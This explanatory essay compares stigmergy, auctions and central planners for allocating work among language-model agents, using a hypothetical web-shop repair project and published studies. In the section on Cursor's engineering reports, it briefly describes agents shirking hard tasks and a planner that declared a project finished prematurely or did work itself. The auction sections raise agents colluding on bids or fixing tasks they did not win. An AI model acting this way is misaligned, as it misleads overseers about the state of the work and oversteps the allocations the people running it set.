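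A team can use traces both to attract agents to a task and to keep them away from it, if each purpose has its own kind of trace. One label can mean "taken, choose something else" and another "stuck, please help". The agents must know what each label means, and the "taken" label must appear before the next agent looks. A "taken" label would not have helped the two agents in the libexpat case, since each chose its next step before the other's work was visible.

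### A test on meeting schedules

The most striking result for stigmergy among language model agents comes from a study published in January. Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, had agents assign meetings to rooms over five days. The schedule was divided into 20 regions, each a two-hour block. Every region had a "pressure", a number that measured how bad that part of the schedule was:

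pressure = gaps + 2 × double bookings + 0.5 × unevenness in room use

The number of meetings still without a slot counted towards the pressure of the whole schedule only. Agents did not send each other messages. They worked in rounds of four steps:

1. The program lowers the recorded fitness of every region, so that an earlier improvement does not protect a region from further changes for ever.
2. For regions whose pressure is above a threshold, agents propose changes, called patches, in parallel. Each agent sees only the region it is working on.
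3. The program tests every patch on a separate copy of the schedule and ranks the patches by how much they reduce the pressure.
4. It applies the best patches that do not conflict, raises the fitness of the regions they changed, and leaves those regions alone for a short time.

A trial succeeded if the agents placed every meeting within 50 rounds without double-booking anybody. Rodriguez ran 1,350 trials, 270 for each of five methods. In the conversation method, three agents discussed one region at a time. In the hierarchical method, a single agent always worked on the region with the highest pressure. Of the other two methods, one took regions in a fixed order and the other took them at random. Each solved 0.4 per cent of the problems.

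| Difficulty | Pressure field | Conversation | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86.7% | 33.3% | 4.4% |
| Medium | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 48.5% | 11.1% | 1.5% |

These differences are large, but good division of work among the agents probably explains little of them. On a separate set of easy problems, one agent using the pressure field solved 25 of 30, two agents solved 28, and four solved 25. If a single agent, with no teammates to coordinate with, does as well as four, most of the advantage must come from how the program chooses regions and tests patches.

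The hierarchical method was also an unusually weak planner. It returned to the worst region after every failure, and since that region was often the hardest to improve, it got stuck there. In two thirds of its trials, it made no changes in 50 rounds. A planner that moved on after a failed attempt would not get stuck this way. Rodriguez argues that handling one region at a time is inherent in central control, but the planners Lin describes create tasks for many workers at once. The pressure-field method also used about 16 times as much text per trial as the hierarchical one, counting what the models read and wrote.

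The method is also partly centralized, because one common validator tests all the patches and picks the winners. The agents are still decentralized in the sense that the validator doesn't assign tasks in advance. It keeps bad or conflicting changes out of the schedule, but it doesn't prevent duplicate effort, since several agents may propose patches for the same region and the program uses only one. Little work is wasted when a patch is a few lines of a timetable. In the web shop, however, four agents could each complete a repair of the rounding error, and three of those repairs would be discarded.

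Rodriguez proves that under certain conditions the agents' separate improvements add up. Suppose a patch lowers the pressure of its own region by δ and raises the pressure of each of the other n − 1 regions by at most ε. The total then falls by at least

δ − (n − 1)ε

If this is always positive, every patch lowers the total pressure, and since the total cannot go below zero, the process must eventually stop. In the scheduling problem ε is zero, because changes in one two-hour block do not affect the pressure in another. With 20 regions and ε = 0.1, a patch would have to improve its own region by more than 1.9 to be sure of lowering the total. Changing the price function from euros to cents might improve one file and break many others, so the guarantee would not cover it. A validator that runs all the shop's tests could catch only the damage those tests cover.

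The proof also assumes that agents keep finding patches that help. The trials covered only meeting scheduling, and the language models used were very small (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) and failed on most of the hard problems. Rodriguez expects larger models to solve more problems under every method without changing how the methods rank, but did not test this.

The evidence for decay is weak. On 30 easy problems with two agents, the full method solved 29 and the same method without decay solved 26, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). A version without decay, the rest period for changed regions, or examples of earlier successful patches solved 27.

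The method did include something like a repelling trace. When agents kept proposing patches that failed, the program stored the failures and added hints to later instructions. Small models had trouble following warnings about what to avoid, so Rodriguez reworded the failures as suggestions of what to try instead. Each hint lost 5 per cent of its weight per round and was deleted when its weight fell below 0.1. A hint that started with a weight of 1 would last about 45 of the 50 rounds, so hardly any hints would have expired before the trial ended.

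### One trained rule for every agent

In Rodriguez's method, a person has to write the formula that guides the agents. *Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) instead trains a language model to react well to traces. Every agent runs a copy of the same small model, which has 4 billion parameters and learned from decisions made by the larger model GPT-4o. The aim is a single local rule that works for any number of agents.

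Each agent sees the task, its own private information and a possible next action based on that information. It also sees the traces that have reached it from its neighbours, the conclusion it is currently committed to, if any, and its remaining budget. It does not see names, roles or the size of the team. It uses this information to decide what to do, whether to leave or pass on a trace, and whether to change its commitment.

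A trace in Waggle carries a claim and four numbers: how new it is, how much evidence supports it, how much evidence conflicts with it, and how many steps it has left. Pheromone fades gradually, but a trace ends after at most eight steps. Passing a trace on uses up at least one step and cannot make the trace stronger. A claim therefore expires unless an agent finds fresh evidence for it.

The main test with language was Silo-Bench, a set of 30 tasks in which each agent holds part of the information and the team has to combine the parts. The agents had nine rounds and could communicate with only a few neighbours. Zou and colleagues compared Waggle with several other methods, including a hand-written rule that also used expiring traces.

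| Agents | Waggle | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.3% | 77.6% |
| 32 | 79.0% | 69.7% |
| 64 | 58.2% | 15.0% |

The hand-written rule did reasonably well in smaller teams but collapsed in larger ones. Zou and colleagues explain that proposals sensible from one agent's viewpoint can become redundant, conflicting or out of date when many agents make them at once. Waggle did better, but with 64 agents it still solved only 17.1 per cent of the hardest tasks.

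A separate comparison shows the effect of training more clearly, because every decision-maker used the same surrounding software. Waggle succeeded in 68.2 per cent of cases, the small model without the training in 39.2 per cent, and a hand-written rule in 27.6 per cent. GPT-4o, with the same local view and no special training for the task, succeeded in 73.6 per cent. A capable general model may therefore be able to follow traces well without task-specific training, which is encouraging for teams that use current models.

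Zou and colleagues also tested whether a team could revise its conclusion. In 40 cases, they let the agents commit to a conclusion and then introduced evidence against it, for instance by moving the target the agents were chasing. The full system recovered in 36 cases. Without decay, it recovered in 33, but it took almost four rounds longer to settle on a new conclusion, and far more outdated information stayed in circulation. Decay mainly made recovery faster, which fits the small effect Rodriguez found.

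Without conflict handling, which lets contrary evidence reopen a commitment, the team recovered in none of the 40 cases. This is partly true by definition, because a case counted as recovered only if contrary evidence had reopened the old commitment. The result still suggests that letting old traces fade does not replace an explicit way to object. In the web shop, an agent that finds the rounding errors needs to be able to mark the decimal prices as wrong, and the other agents need to notice.

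The agents in these tests shared a goal but had conflicting evidence about it, whereas the sales and accounts agents pursue incompatible results when they disagree over tax.

Fixed software, rather than the agents, did some of the work. In ten foraging trials with eight agents each, the agents tried to leave 446 new traces, and a filter blocked 276 of them because they repeated earlier ones. Traces also could not distinguish agents that were all in the same position, because copies that follow the same rule in identical positions leave identical traces. In a test adapted from AgentsNet, where the agents had to elect a single leader, they scored 0.80 when each had a private random number and 0.50 when they did not.

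Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, ask the broader question of whether decentralized agents can build working technologies and outperform agents that search independently. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a glossary entry on the project, describes hundreds of language model agents that start identical and share a simulated space. What they build stays there, and later agents can respond to it much as a termite responds to a pillar.

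## The case for auctions

Traces show an agent which tasks need work, but not which teammate could do each one most efficiently. Suppose one of the web shop's agents has just read all the code that calculates tax. The label "tests failing" on a tax repair is no more likely to attract that agent than any of the other nine. In an auction, every interested agent bids, and the task goes to the agent with the best bid.

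Supporters of auctions like bids because a bid sums up an agent's private knowledge in one number. An agent that knows the tax code can offer to do a repair in one hour when the others ask for three, and nobody has to find out why it is faster. The award gives the task one named owner, even if several agents bid for it, so the others know to leave it alone and an overseer can look up who took it and on what terms.

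### Announcement, bid, award and report

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out a procedure that many later task auctions adapt. It was meant for computers that share no memory and can only send each other messages. For each task, one of them acts as the manager and another as the contractor. These roles last only as long as the task, and a computer can manage one task while working on another. The procedure has four steps:

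1. **Announcement.** The manager sends out a short description of the task, the conditions that bidders must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Each potential contractor ranks the announcements it has received. When it is idle, it bids on the one that suits it best.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids as they arrive. It can accept a satisfactory bid at once or wait for the deadline. The award message contains the details needed to start work.
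4. **Report.** The contractor sends its results, with interim reports if the manager wants them. If the contractor fails, the manager announces the task again.

A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts.

Bids in the contract net contained more than a single number. In Smith's simulation of a traffic-tracking network, each manager needed sensors of different types spread across its area, while each sensor preferred the nearest manager. The sensors' bids therefore listed their positions and equipment. Single numbers are easier to compare, but a manager cannot tell from two prices whether the bidders would complement each other.

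In Smith's protocol, bids were binding and a contractor could have several outstanding, so it could win two tasks and leave one waiting while another contractor sat idle. Letting winners refuse tasks would have required more messages, and allowing only one outstanding bid would have forced contractors to wait for each deadline before bidding on another task.

An announcement may also receive no bids because all the contractors are busy, none ranks the task highly, or none can do it. The manager can ask contractors to reply immediately with the reason. If they are all busy, it should try again later, and if none qualifies, it should relax the conditions. When most contractors are busy, Smith reverses the procedure so that idle contractors announce that they are free. This version would suit the web shop, where there are thirty repairs for ten agents.

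### Auctions among robots

In *Sold!*, Gerkey and Matarić (2002) adapted the contract net for real robots. Each task announcement includes a formula for scoring a robot's fitness for the task, such as its distance from the goal. Every capable robot sends its score, and after 1.5 seconds the auctioneer picks the robot with the best one. The winner gets a time-limited contract, which the auctioneer renews as long as the robot replies and makes enough progress. Otherwise, the auctioneer gives the task to another robot.

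In one experiment, seven robots and a desktop computer with an overhead camera received random tasks for about three hours. The tasks included following an object, guarding a spot and pushing boxes to the edge of the room. The group completed 49 tasks, and robots left twelve times to recharge. Some auctions failed because every capable machine was busy or charging. The auctions needed very little communication, with 3,791 messages averaging 36 bytes.

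In another experiment, two robots pushed a large box towards a goal they could not see. A third robot watched the box and auctioned pushing tasks that lasted three seconds each. The team succeeded in 36 of 40 trials, even though the experimenters disabled one of the pushing robots in 30 of them. In ten trials they cut the power to a robot's motors but left its radio working, so it kept bidding as though it could push. The watcher had to detect that the robot was making no progress and exclude it from later auctions. A robot may not detect its own failure, so the auctioneer needs evidence other than the robot's bids.

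These trials show that auctions can work on unreliable machines, but Gerkey and Matarić did not run the same tasks with another allocation method. They also assumed the robots were honest, which was reasonable because they had programmed the robots themselves.

### When the lowest bid is the wrong choice

Gerkey and Matarić's method gives each task to the best robot then available, even if that robot would be more useful for a later task. To see how much time this can waste, suppose agents A and B must each take one of two repairs, and they need the following numbers of hours.

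| Agent | Date | Rounding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 7 |

If the lowest bid wins first, A gets the date repair, which takes it 2 hours. B must then do the rounding repair, which takes it 7, for a total of 9 hours. If B repairs the date and A the rounding, the total is 6 hours. A is faster at both repairs, but by only one hour on the date and by four on the rounding. Separate bids for each repair do not show this difference.

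An auction with rising prices does. Bertsekas (1992), in *Auction Algorithms for Network Flow Problems*, describes a method in which agents compete for tasks by raising their prices. Nobody has to pay these prices, which only steer the agents' choices. All prices start at zero, and an agent without a task does the following:

1. It adds each task's price to its own cost for that task and picks the task with the lowest sum.
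2. It raises the price of that task by the gap between its best and second-best sums, plus a small amount ε (epsilon).
3. It takes the task. If another agent held it, that agent must bid again.

With ε = 0.1, the auction for the two repairs takes three bids.

| Bidder | Date: cost + price | Rounding: cost + price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | A takes date, price rises to 1.1 |
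| B | 3 + 1.1 = 4.1 | 7 + 0 = 7 | B takes date, price rises to 4.1 |
| A | 2 + 4.1 = 6.1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | A takes rounding, price rises to 3.2 |

B gets the date repair and A gets the rounding, for a total of 6 hours. B could outbid A for the date repair because B's alternative was much worse.

When each of n agents takes one task, the total cost of the auction's assignment is at most nε above the minimum. At the final prices, the cost plus price of each agent's task is within ε of the lowest available to that agent. Summed over all agents, costs plus prices are therefore at most nε higher than for any other assignment. Every assignment includes each task once, so the prices add up to the same amount and cancel out, leaving the same bound on costs alone. In the example, nε is 0.2 hours and all the costs are whole hours, so the assignment must be the best one.

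Bertsekas, who first proposed the method in 1979, notes that a single step can make the solution worse even though the auction ends at an optimal assignment. A small ε can also make the auction slow. Suppose three agents want two equally good tasks, and a third task would take each of them 100 hours longer. With ε = 0.1, they place about a thousand bids before one settles for the third task. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) describes a remedy for such price wars called ε-scaling, which starts with a large ε and then reduces it.

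Copies of one model may have similar costs, so they would be prone to price wars, and asking a language model to make each bid would be wasteful. Instead, each agent could estimate its cost for every repair once, and an ordinary program could then run the auction in a fraction of a second. But a program that has all the costs can also calculate the best assignment directly. The auction is then just one way to calculate the assignment centrally, and the agents supply only the estimates.

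### Agreement without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed the auctioneer. Their consensus-based bundle algorithm is for fleets of vehicles that may be able to contact only their neighbours. It repeats three steps:

1. Each agent builds an ordered list, or bundle, of tasks. It keeps adding the task that would bring it the most extra value, as long as its bid is higher than any it knows of for that task.
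2. Neighbours compare their records of the highest bid for each task and who made it.
3. An agent that finds it has been outbid drops the task and everything it added afterwards, because it had valued the later tasks on the assumption that it would also do the dropped one. It then rebuilds its list.

The process ends when the agents agree on who won each task. Two agents may list the same repair for a while, but they settle the conflict before either starts work.

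Choi and colleagues prove that the agents reach a conflict-free assignment with at least half of the best achievable value. The value guarantee holds only if information about the situation is accurate and no task becomes more valuable to an agent because of others already on its list.

The reason for one half is easiest to see when each agent takes one task and the most valuable remaining bid always wins. Each award can rule out at most two pairings from the best assignment, one with the same agent and one with the same task. Neither can be worth more than the winning pairing, or it would have won instead. The awards together are therefore worth at least half as much as the best assignment.

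Suppose each repair in the example is worth 10 hours of effort. After subtracting the hours each agent would need, the date and rounding repairs are worth 8 and 7 to A, and 7 and 3 to B. With one task each, the algorithm gives A the date and B the rounding, for a value of 11 out of a possible 14. This is the same mistake as awarding the lowest bid first. The guarantee limits how much value the mistake can lose, but there is no such limit on the extra hours it can add. If the rounding repair took B 70 hours and the team had to do both repairs, awarding the lowest bid first would lead to 72 hours of work instead of 6.

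The condition on value often fails in software, because one tax repair makes the next one quicker, and so more valuable, for the same agent. Some tasks also depend on one another. Work on the new invoice page, for example, should wait until it is decided whether the price function uses cents or euros. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, extended the algorithm to tasks whose value depends on their timing or on whether another task has an owner.

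Agents also need to know what the team is trying to minimise. If A does both repairs one after the other, they take 5 hours of work in total instead of 6, but the shop waits 5 hours instead of 3. *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) therefore analyses different bidding rules for different team objectives.

### Choosing who takes the next step

Several studies of auctions among language model agents address an easier problem than the web shop's. Their agents work on one task and bid to take its next step. Such an auction can pick the right specialist, but the other agents wait while the specialist works, so this setup does not test whether many agents can work at once without duplicating effort. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* describes a related use, in which language model providers bid to answer a query.

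In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) had agents buy and sell unfinished work. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, improves the work and sells it on. The agent that completes the task collects the final reward. An agent that buys a half-finished answer for 30 cents, spends 5 on running its model and sells the result for 50 makes a profit of 15. Prices therefore carry part of the final reward back to the agents that did the earlier steps.

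Each agent used a small trained network to estimate the value of the work and decide how far below that value to bid. The language models received no further training. In one test, News Market, eight agents searched four separate collections of documents and a ninth wrote the answer. In another, HotpotQA, ten agents each held one paragraph, and three others tried to answer a question that required facts from two of the paragraphs. The baselines were single agents that chose their own steps, using either the same model or a larger one.

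| Test | Auction | Same model alone | Larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market | 73.4% | 48.4% | 78.8% |
| HotpotQA | 85.0% | 84.8% | 91.2% |

In News Market, the auction came close to the larger model's score for about 0.10 cents per task, compared with 1.06 cents for the larger model and 0.03 cents for the small model alone. In HotpotQA, the auction cost about eight times as much as the small model alone and did no better.

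Training probably accounts for part of the gain in News Market, because the bidding networks learned from experience and the single agents did not. When Gemp and colleagues trained the networks with a different algorithm, the auction's score fell to 40.0 per cent, below the single agent's.

A test on competition mathematics compared the auction more directly with a central controller. Agents bid to propose a solution, check it, improve it or submit it. The auction solved 74.83 per cent of the problems, and the controller, a language model instructed to decide when to check and improve answers, solved 72.59 per cent. Both averaged about one improvement step for every four problems. The difference in accuracy is statistically significant but small, and again only the auction had a trained component.

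The auctions in all three tests relied on a central assessor, a language model that helped the bidding networks evaluate the current state of the work. In News Market and HotpotQA, it gave each agent a relevance score from 0 to 10. Much of the information about who should act next therefore came from that one model.

The market also needs competition. In a separate test with simulated translators, Gemp and colleagues allowed only one bidder for some steps. With no rival, that bidder could offer almost nothing, so the agents before it could not cover their costs and dropped out, and the whole chain failed. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored it. A team with only one specialist for each job would need another way to reward earlier work.

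### Learning when to bid

Agents can also learn to bid and act together. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. One specialised in gathering wood, one in mining and one in crafting. On each turn, the agent with the highest bid acted, and a random draw settled ties.

A winning bid b also set the share of later rewards that the agent passed back to the one before it. Let r be the reward earned on turn t and v the total value that reaches that turn. The training credit for the agent is then

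v(t) = r(t) + b(t + 1) × v(t + 1)

credit(t) = (1 − b(t)) × v(t)

Suppose the wood gatherer wins a turn with a bid of 0.5 and earns nothing. The crafter wins the next turn with a bid of 0.8 and earns the final reward of 6. The crafter passes 80% of the reward, or 4.8, back to the wood gatherer and keeps 1.2. The wood gatherer keeps half of the 4.8, or 2.4, and passes on the rest. An agent that bids high therefore wins more turns but keeps less of the reward.

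To improve the bids, Xu and colleagues went back to turns where at least two agents had wanted to act. They let the runner-up act instead, played on to the end and compared the rewards. They then trained the original winner to prefer whichever bid had led to the better outcome.

The team earned an average reward of 41.5 in new Minecraft worlds, compared with 20.3 for a single model trained on all three roles with the same compute. The team also did better at following routes through buildings (1.23 against 0.52) and answering research questions (21 per cent against 9 per cent).

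Xu and colleagues then kept the trained agents and changed only how the team chose who acts. The agents earned 23.8 when they took turns and 25.4 with the best rival method. This comparison is biased towards bidding, because the agents had learned their skills in a team that used bids. But a team trained from the start to take turns did even worse, reaching about 15 when the bidding team had reached about 42.

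The advantage depended on training the agents to bid. Agents with trained skills but their original bidding behaviour earned 27.2, which is hard to distinguish from the best rival method given the spread of the results. A team of ordinary models untrained in bidding may therefore gain little from this kind of auction.

### Auctions for separate tasks

*Agora* (2026) is closer to the web shop's problem because it auctions separate parts of a task among agents, with bids that combine cost and calibrated confidence. It requires a confidence estimate for every eligible pairing of agent and task part. With ten agents and thirty repairs, the web shop would need 300 estimates.

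In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 agents that received five household tasks in each of 50 rounds. An agent bid only if its expected reward exceeded a penalty for its workload and missing skills. A program then scored the bidders by their skills, reputation and workload.

At first the agents bid on 92 per cent of tasks, but this fell to 72.9 per cent by round 20 and 55 per cent by round 40. The success rate rose from 80 to 94 per cent over the whole simulation. Qi and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to avoid unsuitable tasks and became specialists.

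The simulation is weak evidence for either conclusion about language models. A formula determined when agents bid, and a simulator determined whether each task succeeded based on the agent's skills and workload. The results don't compare the auction with any other allocation method. The agents' average reputation ended at 0.488, close to its starting value of 0.5, so a rise in average reputation cannot explain the improvement.

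The evidence of specialisation is that four of the 20 agents ended up strongest in the same skill and three in another. But if the agents' strongest skills were assigned at random among the ten skills, at least four agents would usually share one. Qi and colleagues also measured how evenly each agent's abilities were spread across the skills. The average hardly changed, from 2.31 to 2.315 bits, and no agent met the researchers' threshold for a specialist.

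An agent can also use prices to decide whether to do a task itself or pay another agent to do it. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's own costs with a contractor's price, delays and risks. This method cut costs by 41.8 per cent in simulations and 20.3 per cent on 240 real tasks. But without occasional random choices, the saving on real tasks fell to 1.9 per cent, so the cost comparison alone missed most of the opportunities to save.

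### What the web shop would need

An auction requires a manager to describe a task before anyone starts it, but a bug report often describes only a symptom. The agent that wins the rounding repair may discover that the cause is a price format used in forty files, which makes the job much larger than the one it bid on. It should then return the task for a new auction or split it up. Smith considered the contract net best suited to problems that divide into fairly independent parts. The contract net would not have helped Carlini's team compile the Linux kernel while that was still one task.

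The agents must also have a rough idea of their costs. *MarketBench* (2026) makes the same point about markets in general, and Gemp and colleagues trained separate bidding networks because language models judge their own costs and chances of success poorly. In software, finding the cause of a bug can be most of the work, so an accurate bid may require doing part of the repair. If ten agents each spend five minutes studying each of thirty repairs, they spend 25 hours on bids, mostly duplicating one another's work. Bidding would take less time if only idle agents bid, as in Smith's system, and relied on what they had already read.

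Losing bidders must respect the award. An agent that lost the auction for the rounding repair may come across the bug during another task and fix it anyway. The repository could accept a repair only from its current owner, but this rule is hard to enforce when one change affects several tasks. An award also does not help if agents collude on their bids, a problem that Gemp and colleagues leave for future work.

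Finally, another agent must be able to replace a winner that fails. Gerkey and Matarić's time-limited contracts allow this, and their robots stop work when a contract expires. A language model agent may not notice during a long test run that its contract has ended. Unless the repository rejects its late changes, the original agent and its replacement may both deliver the same repair.

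## The case for a central planner

An auction assigns tasks but doesn't define them, and supporters of a central planner think defining them matters more. A planner that reads the web shop's whole program before anyone starts can see that the invoice page depends on the price function. It can then decide whether prices are in cents or euros and write the answer into both tasks. An agent that reads only the files for its own repair may never notice that this needs deciding.

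A planner also prevents duplicate work if it divides the task into parts that do not overlap and gives each part one owner. Copies of one model may make similar choices, but this does not matter when the planner assigns the work. Ten workers reporting to one planner also need only ten lines of communication, compared with 45 if every pair negotiates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that keeping all the decisions in one place makes the system easier to debug and gives it clear accountability.

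### Planner, workers and checker

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The planner turns the request into a graph of tasks, with an arrow from each task to any other that needs its result. Workers act only when they receive a task. In the web shop, arrows would run from the price function to the invoice page and the tax report. Once one worker had finished the price function, two others could build the page and the report at the same time. A person can also read the plan and correct it before the work starts.

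Many teams add a reviewer, an agent that approves finished work or sends it back. A strict reviewer can do harm, as Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Division of Labor*. In their experiments on mathematics problems, some teams had a planner, an executor that carried out the plan, and a reviewer. Answers the reviewer approved went to an outside evaluator, which had the solution and gave a hint after each failure. Other teams had the same three agents without role instructions. These teams were just as accurate on their first submitted answer and recovered more often when it was wrong.

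The main reason seems to be that the reviewers held answers back, so their teams got fewer hints. When Yang and colleagues forced teams running on one model to submit an answer in every cycle, the teams recovered from 61.3 per cent of failures, up from 19.8 per cent. The web shop's tests give less help than an evaluator that knows the answer, but they are also an outside check, so a checker should not delay testing repairs for long.

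### What Cursor's engineers tried

The most detailed practical case for planners comes from Cursor, the AI coding tools company where Lin works. The team's first agents had equal status, and each had to lock a shared file before claiming a task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. The team then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

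The trouble with locks is a weak argument against decentralized allocation, because leases would have freed the forgotten locks, and Carlini's agents avoided a shared lock by claiming each task in a separate file. The neglect of hard tasks is a more serious problem. A stimulus that grows while a task waits is meant to solve it, but Lin does not mention trying one.

Planners did not work at once either. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes three versions:

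1. A planner wrote the whole plan in advance, a lead agent handed out the tasks, and a judge decided whether to run another round. The slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan could not adapt to new problems.
2. One agent planned, handed out tasks, reviewed code and merged it, all at the same time. It had too many jobs. At times it stopped starting workers, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early.
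3. A main planner created tasks and gave large areas to subplanners, which could divide them again. Each worker sent its planner a note on what it had done, found and worried about, so the planner could revise the plan.

The third version worked best, and the team used it to build its web browser. Its main planner divides the work but leaves part of the allocation to the workers. The planner receives no information about which worker takes a task, or whether any worker has taken it.

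These engineering reports are not controlled experiments. The team changed its models and instructions as well as its structure, and it did not publish a matched comparison of equal agents and planners. The reports are good evidence that planners can run a very large project, but weaker evidence that equal agents cannot.

In July the team published a closer comparison, described by Lin in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, between an old and a new system that both had planners. Each had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same time limit. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before the team paused it less than two hours into the run, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

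Many of the old system's problems came from dividing the planning among several agents, which brought back duplicate and conflicting work, this time among the planners. Some planners didn't know about each other and built the same component separately, so the program ended up with three SQL packages. Others knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes to the same files.

The new system required planners to make sure that no two branches of the plan decided the same question. Agents also recorded design decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision referenced its document. These documents are traces, and Lin compares another of the system's shared records to the stigmergy of ants and termites. The team changed many things at once, including the version-control software, so comparing the new system with the old one does not show which change helped most.

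The July runs also support an economic argument for planners. A run with an expensive model as planner and a cheap one for the workers cost $1,339, while a run with GPT-5.5, an expensive model, in both roles cost $10,565 and had similar quality. If only the planning needs the best model, using a cheaper one for the workers saves a lot of money.

### Controlled comparisons

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. Teams of up to five agents worked on programming projects of twenty parts each. Some teams had each agent's parts assigned in advance, while in others the agents talked and chose their own.

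The possible gain depends on how much of a project agents can do in parallel. If that share is p and there are N agents, Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, limits the speedup to

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Five agents can therefore be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if p is 0.9, and 1.2 times if p is 0.2. No allocation method can exceed this limit, but a bad one can fall well short of it.

| Median result | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
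|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent. Their members overwrote each other's files, started work that depended on code not yet written, and spent whole rounds discussing what to do. Their one advantage was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones.

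This is strong evidence against letting agents coordinate by talking, but weaker evidence against the methods in the previous sections, because the agents had no clear protocol for claiming tasks. The comparison also favors planners, because the experimenters supplied the list of parts and their dependencies. No model had to work out the division, so the results don't include the overhead of planning or the effects of a bad plan.

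*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, covered more kinds of work. A revised version compared 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In the central design, an orchestrator divided the problem, checked the results and combined them. In the decentralized design, agents debated in rounds until they agreed. Every team had the same total budget as a single agent. The table shows the change in success compared with the single agent.

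| Task | Central | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repairs | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The kind of task mattered much more than the kind of team. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately before the orchestrator combined their findings. Making a wall in Minecraft takes one agent three steps. The orchestrator split the work into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Across all six sets of tasks, central teams succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, decentralized teams 47.7 per cent and single agents 46.6 per cent.

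Kim and colleagues also found that central teams contained errors better. They estimated that errors grew by a factor of 4.4 in central teams, 7.8 in decentralized ones and 17.2 among agents that never communicated. But these figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not wrong final answers, and they did not predict success once the analysis controlled for other factors. Central teams also had lower redundancy, at 0.41 against 0.50. This fits the claim that planners reduce duplicate work, but the paper defines redundancy in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that several agents did.

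The study does not settle how the web shop should divide its repairs, because debating one problem is different from choosing among thirty, and an average budget of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is tiny for a software project. Its results on who needs the better model are also hard to reconcile with Cursor's. In web research, central teams did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with the reverse. Perhaps a worker with a vague question has to use more judgement than one with a detailed programming task.

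*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tested fifteen settings between fully central and fully decentralized. A coordinator split each problem into parts and sent each part to either a centrally managed team or a decentralized one. The setting determined the probability of each choice. An intermediate setting did best in five of six cases, but no single setting was best in all six.

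The benefit in the five cases may come from having a coordinator divide the problem, whoever then does the parts, rather than from a compromise between central and decentralized control. Only the intermediate settings divided the problem, while at both extremes the team received it whole. In one of the five cases, the best setting sent every part to the decentralized team. In the sixth case, a set of reasoning puzzles, the decentralized team scored 95.3 per cent when it received each problem whole, better than any setting that divided it. Dochkina's teams did better taking turns than under a coordinator, which is another reason to doubt that planners always help.

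### Agents that chose where to look

The best evidence against assigning work in advance comes from Anthropic's August tests, in which agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. In one method, agents worked alone on sections of code Anthropic had assigned them. In the other, 45 agents received the same instructions, chose their own targets, shared findings on a forum and reviewed each other's work. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

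| | Assigned sections | Own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |

Anthropic had told the assigned agents to look in the core directories, and about half of the 266 flaws found by the agents with free choice were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. If the agents with free choice found 133 flaws there, they used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, even counting the tokens they used elsewhere. The assigned agents used about 310,000 per flaw, but they found only 21 flaws, so much of that gap could be chance.

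The similar results make sense because the assigned agents had separate sections, so there was little duplication for a forum to prevent. Within a directory, both groups did much the same reading with the same model. The forum also used tokens. Free choice helped mainly because agents could leave places where flaws were hard to find and move to places where flaws were easier to find.

The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary. But the assigned agents found only 21 flaws, so the other group also found more than half of these. Half of the other group's flaws were in areas where the assigned agents were not looking, so they could not overlap. If both groups had drawn their core flaws at random from one pool, an overlap of 12 would suggest a pool of about 133 × 21/12, or 230 flaws. The assigned agents had found less than a tenth of that pool,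 so most of the other group's discoveries were bound to be new.

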